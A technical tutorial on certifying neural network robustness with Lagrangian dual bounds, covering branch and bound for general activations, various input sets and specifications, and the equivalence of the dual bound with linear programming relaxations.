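*Make Sure You're Unsure* also derives new upper bounds for softmax, because the predictions of networks with random weights are averages of softmax values.

### Splitting the intervals of general functions

Branch and bound can recover much of what these relaxations lose. In the $-x^2$ example, splitting the input interval at 0 makes $p$ and $q$ both non-negative in one case and both non-positive in the other. Their product is then never negative, so zero multipliers give the exact bound of 0 in both cases.

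Much of the work on branch and bound assumes ReLU networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), for instance, adopts ReLU "following many existing works". A ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so 0 is the obvious place to split it. A sigmoid or a sine is still curved after any split, so a verifier has to choose where to split and may have to split the same neuron again.

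*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method for such functions. GenBaB encloses each function between two straight lines and looks for the cut in the input interval that leaves the smallest total area between the lines on the two sides. Finding this cut during verification would take too long, so the program computes cuts for many intervals in advance and stores them in a table. During verification, it looks up the closest interval, and it cuts in the middle if the table has no valid entry.

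GenBaB splits the inputs to a nonlinear operation rather than the operation itself, because one value is often an input to several operations. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the cell state enters both a tanh and a product, so a single split can tighten the bounds on both. For functions with several inputs, the program measures a volume instead of an area. The method also handles the products and divisions in vision transformers.

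*Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies systems controlled by neural networks, explains that splitting a neuron may not tighten linear bounds by itself, because linear bounding methods bound each neuron independently and do not pass the new constraint on. The tool β-CROWN solves this by adding the constraint to the objective with a non-negative Lagrange multiplier, and Shi and colleagues do the same. In the dual function of Dvijotham and colleagues, a split shortens the interval in the neuron's small problem, so the split needs no extra multiplier.

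The gains are largest for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, GenBaB raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. It has since become part of α,β-CROWN.

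## Handling different input sets and specifications

Like a new activation function, a new input set changes only one part of the dual function, the input term. A new specification changes only the terms for the output. The input term is

$$f_0(\mu^0) = \max_{x^0 \in \mathcal{S}} \ w \cdot x^0 - b^0 \cdot \mu^0, \qquad w = -(W^0)^\top \mu^0.$$

The multipliers are unconstrained, so $w$ can be almost any vector. We therefore need to be able to efficiently maximise $w \cdot x$ over $\mathcal{S}$ for every $w$, or at least compute an upper bound on the maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues also require $\mathcal{S}$ to be bounded, which keeps the maximum finite.

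### Boxes and norm balls

For a box, the maximum has the same form as the one for the hidden activations:

$$\max_{\underline{x} \le x \le \overline{x}} w \cdot x = [w]_+ \cdot \overline{x} + [w]_- \cdot \underline{x}.$$

A norm ball contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of a central input $\hat{x}$, where a norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the distance. Any such input has the form $\hat{x} + \epsilon u$ with $\|u\| \le 1$, so

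$$\max_{\|x - \hat{x}\| \le \epsilon} w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + \epsilon \max_{\|u\| \le 1} w \cdot u = w \cdot \hat{x} + \epsilon\, \|w\|_*.$$

The last maximum over $u$ is the definition of the dual norm $\|w\|_*$. For the usual norms it has a simple formula:

| Norm that limits the change | Dual norm of $w$ | Value for $w = (3, -4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any coordinate ($\ell_\infty$) | Sum of absolute values | 7 |
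| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | Euclidean length | 5 |
| Sum of absolute changes ($\ell_1$) | Largest absolute value | 4 |

The formula in Dvijotham and colleagues' appendix omits the centre and the radius. It also subtracts the dual norm, which gives a minimum instead of a maximum, so a program that copied it would not be sound.

Pixel values usually have to stay within a fixed range as well, so the input set is the overlap of a ball and a box. The maximum over the overlap is at most the smaller of the maxima over the ball and the box, so that smaller value is a valid bound.

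The same formula gives good intermediate bounds for the first layer. If $W_k$ is the $k$-th row of $W^0$, then $z_k$ lies within $\epsilon \|W_k\|_*$ of its value at the centre. For a Euclidean ball, interval arithmetic would first enclose the ball in a box, so it would use the sum of the absolute values of $W_k$'s entries instead of the Euclidean length of $W_k$. With 784 inputs, that sum can be up to 28 times as large.

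### Changing only a few coordinates

Some attacks change a few pixels by any amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. Suppose at most $k$ coordinates may differ from $\hat{x}$, each within its own limits. The most that coordinate $i$ can add to $w \cdot x$ is its gain,

$$\gamma_i = \max\big(w_i(\overline{x}_i - \hat{x}_i),\ w_i(\underline{x}_i - \hat{x}_i)\big),$$

which is never negative. At most $k$ coordinates contribute, so the maximum is $w \cdot \hat{x}$ plus the sum of the $k$ largest gains. If each of the $k$ coordinates may also move by at most $\epsilon$, and the limits do not interfere, the gain is just $\epsilon |w_i|$. For colour images, we add up the gains of a pixel's three channels and treat the pixel as one coordinate.

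Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, work through a case with three inputs in $[-1, 1]$, of which two may change:

| Coordinate | Weight $w_i$ | Value $\hat{x}_i$ | Gain $\gamma_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $-0.3$ | 2.6 |
| 2 | $-3$ | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.65 | 2.45 |

At the centre, $w \cdot \hat{x} = 3.95$. The two largest gains are 3 and 2.6, so the maximum is $9.55$. The third coordinate has the largest weight but the smallest gain, because it is already close to its upper limit. If all three coordinates could change, the maximum would be 12.

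Interval arithmetic alone can't verify this input set. Any single pixel can take any value, so the smallest box around the set contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives all of them the same label. The intermediate bounds therefore have to use the gains too, at least in the first layer.

### Discrete sets and their convex hulls

$\mathcal{S}$ does not have to be convex, or even connected, to meet the requirement. Suppose the input has one entry per edge of a graph, each 0 or 1, and the edges marked 1 must form a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the points without forming a loop. A complete graph on 10 points has 100 million spanning trees, but we can find the one with the largest total weight by going through the 45 edges from heaviest to lightest and keeping each one unless it closes a loop.

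Dvijotham and colleagues also list cuts, the sets of edges that run between two groups of points. That example is doubtful because the entries of $w$ can be positive, and finding the heaviest cut in a graph with positive weights is NP-hard. We can still use an upper bound, such as the sum of the positive weights, but it may be loose.

The dual bound can be looser than necessary when $\mathcal{S}$ is nonconvex. The convex hull of $\mathcal{S}$ consists of all weighted averages of its points, and a linear function's value at an average is the average of its values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The input term is therefore the same for $\mathcal{S}$ and its hull. If the intermediate bounds also hold throughout the hull, as those from interval arithmetic do, then the dual function bounds the violation over the whole hull, including inputs outside $\mathcal{S}$.

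Suppose a network computes $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $1 - |x|$, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains only $-1$ and $1$. The output is 0 for both inputs but 1 at $x = 0$, which lies in the convex hull of $\mathcal{S}$. With the interval $[-1, 1]$ for both neurons, no multipliers can give an upper bound below 1. If we verify the two inputs separately, both upper bounds are 0.

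The same problem arises with rotated images. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) proves that if a single pass with linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies their convex hull, which includes their averages. The average of two rotated images of a "three" may look like an "eight", which a good classifier should label differently. So a verifier has to split a large range of angles into smaller ranges and certify each one separately.

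For attacks that change at most $k$ pixels, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe the hull exactly. They measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the distance to its limit in that direction. An image is in the hull if every pixel is within its limits and these fractions add up to at most $k$. With $k = 1$, the hull for a 784-pixel image includes images in which every pixel has moved $1/784$ of the way to a limit.

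Leaving out the pixel limits barely increases this set's volume but makes the bounds much looser. One pixel can then move $k$ times as far as its limits would allow, so the maximum gain becomes $k$ times the largest single gain. In the example above, the bound rises from $9.55$ to $9.95$. In experiments with more than four changed pixels, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found that even the box around the whole set gave better results than the set without pixel limits, despite the box's far greater volume.

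The sum of the largest gains is often too weak on its own. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added it to the bound propagation tool GPUPoly and allowed one changed pixel per image. On a fully connected MNIST classifier, the tool certified 94 of the 97 images that an exact verifier had found robust. On four convolutional MNIST classifiers, it certified between 0 and 57 images, although at least 93 were robust for each. It certified none for the two clothing-image classifiers or the CIFAR-10 classifier. Optimised multipliers might do better than a single pass of bound propagation, but their bounds would still have to hold over the whole hull.

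Branching helps here as well. An image with $28 \times 28$ pixels has about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five pixels, too many to check one at a time. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into cases that limit how many changed pixels may lie outside a chosen group. We can still maximize a linear function in each case by taking the largest gains in order and skipping pixels outside the group once the limit is reached. With five changed pixels, its verifier settled 87.2% of the candidate problems for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier tool.

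### Several linear conditions

A specification may require several linear inequalities, $c^i \cdot x^L + d^i \le 0$ for $i = 1, \dots, m$, to hold on $\mathcal{S}$. We can verify them separately by solving $m$ dual problems and checking that every bound is at most 0. Each problem has its own multipliers, but the problems can share the same intermediate bounds.

Each of the nine specifications for the digit classifier, for example, rules out a targeted misclassification, in which the attacker aims for the wrong label that has $+1$ in $c$. Even if some of the nine proofs fail, the others show which labels an attacker cannot reach.

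If a specification joins two inequalities with "or", at least one has to hold, so the violation is the smaller of their left-hand sides $v_1$ and $v_2$. Since $\min(v_1, v_2) = v_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(v_1 - v_2)$, we can compute it with an extra layer at the end of the network, which makes the specification linear again.

### Monotonicity

A lender might want a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises. For a network with a single output $y$ and a nominal input $x^{\text{nom}}$, Dvijotham and colleagues write this property as

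$$\mathcal{S} = \{x : x \ge x^{\text{nom}}\}, \qquad y(x^{\text{nom}}) - y(x) \le 0.$$

In the usual notation, $c = -1$ and $d = y(x^{\text{nom}})$. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* explicitly allows $d$ to depend on the nominal input.

This input set is unbounded as written, although the paper requires a bounded one. The input term is infinite if any entry of $w$ is positive, and interval arithmetic may not give finite limits for the neurons. We therefore need an upper limit on each input, such as the highest income the system accepts, which turns $\mathcal{S}$ into a box.

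Even then, a proof covers only comparisons with one nominal input. To prove monotonicity everywhere, we can run two copies of the network on inputs $x \le x'$ and bound $y(x) - y(x')$. The input set is easy to handle, because each pair $(x_i, x'_i)$ lies in a triangle and we only need to check its three corners. But $y(x) - y(x')$ is 0 whenever $x = x'$, so the proof works only if the dual bound is exactly 0.

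Even the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1, 1]$ fails this test, although it is monotonic. The running example is the case $x = x'$, where the best dual bound was $0.5$, and also allowing $x < x'$ cannot lower that bound. A verifier would have to split the problem into cases or prove a weaker claim, such as that the output never falls by more than a small tolerance.

### Counting switches and adding digits

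Dvijotham and colleagues also tried two tasks in which they combined many dual bounds. In the first, networks predicted from a GitHub repository's history whether it would have more than 40 commits within 250 days. The inputs included the time left and the progress towards 40 commits. The prediction may switch between "yes" and "no" as the days pass, and users would prefer few switches. The aim was to bound the largest number of switches possible when an attacker could change each input by up to 3% at every time step.

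For each day $t$, the dual bounds give a set $R_t$ of predictions that they cannot rule out. Dynamic programming then finds the sequence with the most switches. Let $M_t(j)$ be the largest number of switches up to day $t$ if that day's prediction is $j$. Then

$$M_t(j) = \max_{i \in R_{t-1}} \big( M_{t-1}(i) + [\,i \ne j\,] \big) \quad \text{for } j \in R_t,$$

where the bracket is 1 if $i \ne j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the verifier cannot rule out either answer on days 1 and 3, but proves that the answer on days 2 and 4 is always "yes". The sequence no, yes, no, yes then has three switches, so three is the bound. It is valid because a sound verifier never removes a prediction that the attacker can produce. It may be loose, since the dual bounds may leave in an answer that no attack can cause, and a single attack may not be able to produce the worst answers on different days.

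The results, averaged over 100 repositories not used to train the networks, appear only as a plot. Early predictions were easy to attack because they were based on little information.

In the second task, a classifier reads two MNIST digits and a program adds its answers. The attacker can perturb both images, but the two perturbation sizes must satisfy $\epsilon_a + \epsilon_b \le \epsilon$. The question is how far the predicted sum can be from the true one. Dvijotham and colleagues do not explain how they encoded this problem. One simple way is to use dual bounds to find, for each image and each wrong label, a radius below which the label is impossible, and then to find the largest error among pairs of labels whose radii add up to at most $\epsilon$.

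For example, suppose the digits are 3 and 5. Turning the 3 into an 8 takes a perturbation of at least $0.06$, turning the 5 into a 9 takes at least $0.05$, and every other change takes more than $0.1$. With a shared budget of $0.1$, the attacker can make at most one of the two changes, so the largest possible error is 5. If each image had its own budget of $0.1$, the bound would be 9.

Dvijotham and colleagues report tight bounds for this task on a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, trained on adversarial images. Their plot covers one randomly chosen pair of images, so it is weak evidence of how the method would do on other pairs.

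### Nonlinear specifications

Some properties are not linear in the output. Let $F(x^L)$ be the specification function, in place of $c \cdot x^L + d$. For a linear specification, setting $\lambda^{L-1} = -c$ removed the output variable from the Lagrangian. Now $\lambda^{L-1}$ stays free, and the dual function gains an output term:

$$\max_{\underline{x}^L \le x \le \overline{x}^L} \ F(x) + \lambda^{L-1} \cdot x.$$

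The rest of the dual function does not change, and weak duality and the convexity of $g$ hold for any $F$. The difficulty is solving this one problem or bounding it from above. If $F$ is a weighted sum of softmax probabilities, *Make Sure You're Unsure* shows how to solve the problem exactly in time proportional to $3^K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. For ten labels, $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, and the work can run in parallel.

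Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, allow $F$ to depend on the input as well as the output. They call a specification convex-relaxable if one can efficiently compute a bounded convex set that contains every possible combination of input, output and value of $F$. They then maximise the value of $F$ over the points that lie in this set and satisfy the layer-wise hull relaxation of the network. They solve the resulting problems with standard linear and semidefinite programming solvers, not subgradient steps, so their results show how tight such relaxations are but not how quickly a dual method would reach the same bounds.

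**Semantic consistency.** Mistaking a dog for a cat is usually less serious than mistaking it for a truck. Qin and colleagues gave each pair of CIFAR-10 labels a distance based on WordNet, a database of word meanings. Any two animals, or any two vehicles, are at most $0.22$ apart, while an animal and a vehicle are at least $0.26$ apart. The specification says that the expected distance from the true label, weighted by the network's softmax probabilities, is at most $0.23$. Write $y_j$ for the score of label $j$ and $d_j$ for its distance from the true label. Multiplying by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive, gives

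$$\sum_j (d_j - 0.23)\, e^{y_j} \le 0.$$

Each score now has its own term, so the output problem splits into one small problem per label. If $d_j > 0.23$, the function $(d_j - 0.23)\,e^{y} + \lambda_j y$ curves upwards and its maximum is at an end of the interval. If $d_j < 0.23$, it curves downwards, and we also check the point $y = \log\frac{\lambda_j}{0.23 - d_j}$ when $\lambda_j$ is positive and the point lies in the interval. Qin and colleagues instead relaxed each exponential to the region between its curve and the straight line joining its ends, then replaced the curve with tangents to get a linear program.

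They compared the share of test images they could verify with the share for which an attack found no counterexample. For perturbations of up to 6 pixel units, the two differed by less than 0.9 percentage points. The classifier had 860,000 parameters, and the solver took about 3 to 10 seconds per image. But Qin and colleagues had trained the network to be easy to verify, so the gap could be much larger for a network trained without verification in mind.

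**Downstream error.** Qin and colleagues also studied the sum of two digits, but they bounded the expected error instead of the worst one. The expected error is a sum over all 100 pairs of labels, and each term contains the product of two softmax probabilities. Even without the denominators, each score appears in ten terms, so the problem no longer splits by label. The relaxation was also looser. The main text gives a gap of less than 1.5 points at 2 pixel units and about 13 at 6, while the appendix gives 4.2 and 19.9 for what seems to be the same test. With four digits, the gap at 2 pixel units grew to 26.1 points. The specification that the classifier should never be completely certain also contains products, and its gap at 2 pixel units was 19.9 points.

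**Energy conservation.** A pendulum with friction should never gain energy. Qin and colleagues trained small networks, with 120 parameters, to predict its next state from its current one. For a pendulum of mass $m$ and length $\ell$, at height $h$ and with angular velocity $\omega$, the energy is

$$E = m g h + \tfrac12 m \ell^2 \omega^2,$$

where $g$ here is the acceleration due to gravity. The specification function is the energy of the predicted state minus the energy of the current state, so it depends on both ends of the network. In the Lagrangian, the first part joins the output term and the second joins the input term. Each contains the square of only one variable, so over a box of states we can solve both problems with a short formula.

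Qin and colleagues used a relaxation that covers any quadratic specification. It replaces each product of two variables with a new variable constrained by linear inequalities. For example, $(p - \underline{p})(q - \underline{q}) \ge 0$ holds for all allowed $p$ and $q$, so the variable that stands for $pq$ must be at least $\underline{q}\,p + \underline{p}\,q - \underline{p}\,\underline{q}$. Also requiring a matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite makes the problem slower to solve. This requirement let them verify only 0.9% more test points at perturbation radii up to 0.02, and 4.8% more at larger radii. Richer multipliers can also use such conditions, and later work applied them to quadratic specifications for generative decoders and to probabilistic specifications.

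Because there were only three state variables, a fine grid of about 239,000 points could serve as a reference, although it proves nothing about the states between its points. At a radius of 0.02, the property held on the grid for 73.98% of test states, and the relaxation verified 70.00%. At 0.06, the gap grew to 22.05 percentage points.

Qin and colleagues had trained this network with a penalty for violating energy conservation. They then compared it with one trained only to predict the next state. At a radius of 0.06, they report verifying 64.16% of test states for the first network and 34.53% for the second. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the 22-point gap, which would leave at most about 52%. The second network had a smaller error for a single step (0.054 compared with 0.072), but over 200 steps the first network's predictions followed the real pendulum much more closely and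 came to rest, while the second's kept swinging.

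## How the dual bound compares with linear programming bounds

Linear programming gave upper bounds for ReLU networks before the Lagrangian dual did. In 2017, Ehlers replaced each ReLU equation with a few linear inequalities, which turns the verification problem into a linear program. If both methods use the same intermediate bounds, the best dual bound for a ReLU network is exactly the optimal value of Ehlers's program, even though the dual method starts from the ReLU equations themselves.

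### The triangle relaxation

Take an ambiguous ReLU, with $\underline{z} < 0 < \overline{z}$. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, one from $(\underline{z}, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and one from there to $(\overline{z}, \overline{z})$. The convex hull of the graph is the triangle with these three corners, and three inequalities describe it:

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le s\,(z - \underline{z}), \qquad \text{where } s = \frac{\overline{z}}{\overline{z} - \underline{z}}.$$

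The inequalities $x \ge 0$ and $x \ge z$ keep the output on or above the graph. The last inequality keeps it on or below the line joining the two ends of the graph, which has slope $s$.

The other neurons need no relaxation, because $x = z$ or $x = 0$ is already linear. Write $T^l_k$ for the triangle of an ambiguous neuron, or for the line segment of a fixed one. The relaxed problem is then

$$\begin{aligned} \max \quad & c \cdot x^L + d \\ \text{subject to} \quad & z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \quad l = 0, \dots, L-1, \\ & (z^l_k,\, x^{l+1}_k) \in T^l_k \quad \text{for every neuron}, \\ & x^0 \in \mathcal{S}. \end{aligned}$$

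If $\mathcal{S}$ is a box, this is a linear program whose size is proportional to the network's. Every real run of the network satisfies the constraints, so the program's maximum is an upper bound on the maximum violation.

A triangle is tallest at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to $-s\,\underline{z}$. This height is $0.5$ for the interval $[-1, 1]$ but only about $0.09$ for $[-0.1, 1]$. A neuron whose interval extends only slightly past zero on one side therefore adds little looseness to the relaxation.

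### Why the original equations give nothing extra

For fixed multipliers, each neuron contributes the maximum of $\mu z - \lambda h(z)$ to the dual function. If we write $x$ for $h(z)$, this is the maximum of the linear function $\mu z - \lambda x$ over the graph of $h$. As with nonconvex input sets, the maximum of a linear function over a set does not change when we replace the set by its convex hull. For a ReLU,

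$$\max_{\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}} \ \mu z - \lambda h(z) \;=\; \max_{(z, x) \in T} \ \mu z - \lambda x.$$

The right-hand side is a linear function over a triangle, so its maximum is at a corner. The values at the corners are $\mu \underline{z}$, $0$ and $(\mu - \lambda)\overline{z}$, the same three candidates as in the formula for ambiguous neurons.

The right-hand side is also the neuron's term in a dual of the linear program. To see this, give the output of each activation a variable of its own, $y^l$, require $(z^l_k, y^l_k) \in T^l_k$, and add the equation $x^{l+1} = y^l$. Now attach $\mu^l$ to the linear layers and $\lambda^l$ to the new equations:

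$$c \cdot x^L + d + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \mu^l \cdot (z^l - W^l x^l - b^l) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \lambda^l \cdot (x^{l+1} - y^l).$$

Maximising this over the triangles, the boxes and $\mathcal{S}$ gives the same terms as before, except that $\mu z - \lambda y$ is maximised over the triangle instead of $\mu z - \lambda h(z)$ over the interval. These two maxima are equal for every choice of multipliers, so the program's dual function is $g$. Linear programs satisfy strong duality, so the smallest value of $g$ equals the optimal value of the triangle relaxation.

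Dvijotham and colleagues proved this equivalence for ReLU networks in 2018 by a more direct calculation. They gave each ambiguous neuron one non-negative multiplier for the two lower sides of the triangle and another for the upper side, then minimised over everything except the difference between the two multipliers. The result is the largest of the three corner values and a fourth number, $\lambda\,\underline{z}\,\overline{z}/(\overline{z} - \underline{z})$, which is the value of $\mu z - \lambda x$ at the point on the upper side where $z = 0$. This fourth number is a weighted average of the values at the two ends of that side, so it never exceeds the larger of them, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

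We can check the result on the running example, where the objective is $y_1 - y_2$ and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two ReLU outputs. Both intervals are $[-1, 1]$ and $s = \tfrac12$. For an input $x$, the triangles allow $y_1$ to be as large as $(x + 1)/2$ and $y_2$ to be as small as $\max(0, x)$. The difference is largest at $x = 0$, where it equals $0.5$, the minimum of $g$.

The gap arises because each neuron has its own triangle, and no constraint requires two neurons with the same pre-activation to have the same output. The intermediate bounds in this example are exact, and the program keeps the equations $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = x$, so neither causes the gap. At $x = 0$, one output can be $0.5$ while the other is $0$. In the first neuron's triangle, the point $(0, 0.5)$ is halfway between $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, whose $z_1$ values, $-1$ and $1$, tie when the multipliers are optimal.

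### Other activation functions

Salman and colleagues extended the equivalence to other activation functions in 2019. On the pre-activation interval, their layer-wise hull relaxation bounds each output below by the largest convex function that never exceeds $h$ and above by the smallest concave function that never falls below $h$. For a ReLU, the region between them is the triangle. For a sigmoid or tanh, straight lines and parts of the curve bound the region.

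The theorem says that the best dual bound equals the optimal value of this relaxation, under three assumptions:

- The input set is convex. For a nonconvex set, the equality holds with the set's convex hull in its place, because the input term is the same for both.
- No two outputs of a nonlinear layer depend on the same pre-activation. Salman and colleagues call such a layer non-interactive. Ordinary activation functions satisfy the condition, and so does max-pooling if its windows do not overlap.
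- The two bounding functions have limited slope on the interval.

Salman and colleagues say their analysis covers ReLU, step functions, ELU, sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows, all of which are non-interactive. A nonlinear specification function is also non-interactive because it counts as a layer with a single output.

If max-pooling windows overlap, the hull argument still holds for the layer as a whole. But the layer's hull can be smaller than the region obtained by bounding each output separately, and it no longer has a simple description.

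The slope condition guarantees that some multipliers reach the optimal value. Without it, there may be none. Suppose a network computes $\sqrt{x}$, its only allowed input is 0, and the pre-activation has the valid but loose interval $[0, 1]$. The hull relaxation gives the exact maximum, 0. For $\mu \le -\tfrac12$, the dual bound is $1/(4|\mu|)$, which approaches 0 as $\mu \to -\infty$ but never reaches it, because the square root is infinitely steep at 0.

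Textbooks usually prove strong duality under Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly. Verification problems can violate it. For example, if a neuron has weight 0 and bias $-1$, its pre-activation is always $-1$. With the interval $[-1, 1]$, the upper and lower bounding functions meet at that point, so no point can satisfy both inequalities strictly. Splitting a neuron's interval in branch and bound can have the same effect. This doesn't matter for a triangle relaxation, because strong duality for linear programs doesn't require Slater's condition. For curved activation functions, Salman and colleagues avoid the condition by proving that a small change in the constraints changes the optimal value by at most a proportionate amount.

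The sigmoid version of the running example, with inputs in $[-4, 4]$, illustrates the general theorem. At $x = 0$, the upper bounding function is about $0.600$ and the lower one about $0.400$. The difference between the unrounded values is $0.199$, which is the dual bound found earlier with multipliers of about $\mp 0.145$. The straight part of each bounding function has slope $0.145$. Similarly, in the ReLU example, the best multipliers were $\mp 0.5$, and the upper side of the triangle has slope $0.5$.

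For max-pooling, the best dual bound can be tighter than the bound from Ehlers's linear program, because his max-pooling inequalities are looser than the convex hull. For example, if $z_1 \in [0, 2]$ and $z_2 \in [1, 3]$, the true output at $(1, 2)$ is 2, but the hull allows outputs up to $2.5$ and Ehlers's inequality allows up to 3.

By the theorem, the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, so either can be solved to get the bound. Salman and colleagues recommend the dual when the bounding functions are curved, because the constraints of the relaxed problem may then have no simple formula.

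### When the two bounds differ

The dual bound equals the linear program's optimal value only at the best multipliers. In the running example, the dual function is $0.75$ at the multipliers $(-0.25, 0.25)$, while the linear program's optimal value is $0.5$. Stopping the dual computation early therefore gives a valid bound that is usually looser than the optimal value, and never tighter if both use the same intermediate bounds.

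Changing the intermediate bounds changes both the linear programming bound and the dual bound. If both pre-activations have the interval $[-r, r]$, the upper side of each triangle passes through $(0, r/2)$, so the linear program gives $r/2$. This matches the best dual bound found earlier for the same intervals. For $r = 2$, the best possible result is 1, which is worse than the $0.75$ obtained by stopping a dual computation early with the exact intervals. Comparing two verifiers is therefore a poor test of their final bounding steps unless both start from the same intermediate bounds. If a dual bound for a ReLU network is below the optimal value of the triangle relaxation, the intermediate bounds were different or one of the computations contains an error.

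### Multipliers from one backward pass

Some fast verifiers never optimise the multipliers. They set all of them in one pass from the output to the input, which amounts to the following steps for a ReLU network:

1. Start with $\lambda^{L-1} = -c$.
2. Compute $\mu$ from $\lambda$ for each neuron in the layer. If the neuron is always active, set $\mu = \lambda$, and if it is always inactive, set $\mu = 0$. If it is ambiguous, set $\mu = s\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is negative and $\mu = \alpha\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is positive, where $\alpha$ is any number from 0 to 1.
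3. Set $\lambda^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top \mu^l$ and repeat step 2 for the layer before, until you reach the input.

The resulting value of the dual function is

$$g = d \;+\; \max_{x^0 \in \mathcal{S}} \Big( -\big((W^0)^\top \mu^0\big) \cdot x^0 \Big) \;-\; \sum_{l} b^l \cdot \mu^l \;+\; \sum_{\text{ambiguous}} s\,[\lambda]_-\,\underline{z}.$$

For an ambiguous neuron with a negative $\lambda$, $\mu\underline{z}$ and $(\mu - \lambda)\overline{z}$ move in opposite directions as $\mu$ changes. Setting $\mu = s\lambda$ makes them equal, which minimises the neuron's term for that $\lambda$. For a positive $\lambda$, every $\mu$ between 0 and $\lambda$ gives the smallest possible value, 0. The method is greedy because it minimises each neuron's term without accounting for how the choice of $\mu$ affects the layers before it.

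Bound propagation computes the same bounds in a different way. It writes the specification function in terms of the last activations and replaces each ReLU with a straight line. If the neuron's coefficient is positive, this line is the upper side of the triangle. If it is negative, the line is $\alpha z$, which never lies above the ReLU's graph. Bound propagation then substitutes $z = Wx + b$ and continues with the previous layer until only the input variables remain. The coefficients of the activations are $-\lambda$, and those of the pre-activations are $-\mu$.

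Salman and colleagues used this correspondence to classify existing methods. For a general $\alpha$, the backward pass is the algorithm that Kolter and Wong derived from the dual of Ehlers's program. With $\alpha = s$, it gives the bounds of Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify, three tools from different groups. CROWN and DeepPoly give the same bounds and choose $\alpha$ separately for each neuron. They minimise the area between the two lines by setting $\alpha = 1$ if $\overline{z}$ is larger than $|\underline{z}|$ and $\alpha = 0$ if it is smaller.

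In the running example, the pass starts with $\lambda = (-1, 1)$. The first neuron gets $\mu_1 = -\tfrac12$ and contributes $\tfrac12$, and the second gets $\mu_2 = \alpha$ and contributes nothing. The input adds $|\alpha - \tfrac12|$, so the bound is

$$\tfrac12 + \left|\alpha - \tfrac12\right|.$$

With $\alpha = s = \tfrac12$, a single pass finds the best possible dual bound. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic. According to Salman and colleagues, the area rule usually gives better results than a fixed slope, but it does not determine $\alpha$ here because every value leaves the same area when the interval is symmetric. A program that breaks the tie with 0 or 1 would get the weaker bound of 1.

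One can also minimise the bound over the slopes $\alpha$, but the bound is not convex in them because the backward pass multiplies the slopes of one layer by those of the next. Kolter and Wong's reformulation therefore lacks the convexity that $g$ has in $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

The pass also needs intermediate bounds, and running a separate pass for every hidden neuron makes the total work grow with the square of the number of layers. Stopping each pass after a few layers and using interval bounds from there takes less computation. In the dual function, this sets the multipliers of all earlier layers to zero. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, makes the number of layers each pass covers a setting, chosen separately for each layer of the network. Setting it to 0 everywhere gives interval arithmetic, and running every pass back to the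 input gives a method like CROWN or Fast-Lin.

All these choices produce multipliers, so none of the resulting bounds can be tighter than the triangle relaxation with the same intermediate bounds.

### The 2019 experiment

Fast bounds often left a wide gap between a network's verified error rate and the error rate that attacks achieved. Better multipliers could close the gap only if the triangle relaxation itself was tight. Salman and colleagues tested this by solving the relaxation exactly, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Most of that time went into computing the intermediate bounds. For each hidden neuron, they solved linear programs for its lower and upper limits, then used those limits in the programs for the next layer. In total, they solved roughly 100 million linear programs.

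They compared the result with the greedy backward pass of Kolter and Wong, a projected gradient descent attack, and an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit. The table gives bounds on the adversarial error rate for an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, trained in three ways. The perturbation size $\epsilon$ is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver (lower and upper bound) | Best linear program (upper bound) | Greedy pass (upper bound) |
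|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make the greedy bound small | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To make the greedy bound small | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network trained on attacked images, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the greedy bound is 55.5 percentage points above the attack bound. Solving the relaxation exactly removes fewer than 10 of those points. A stronger attack could not close the remaining gap, because the exact solver proved that the error rate is at most 34.37%. The linear programs therefore failed to certify at least 27% of the test images even though the network is robust on them.

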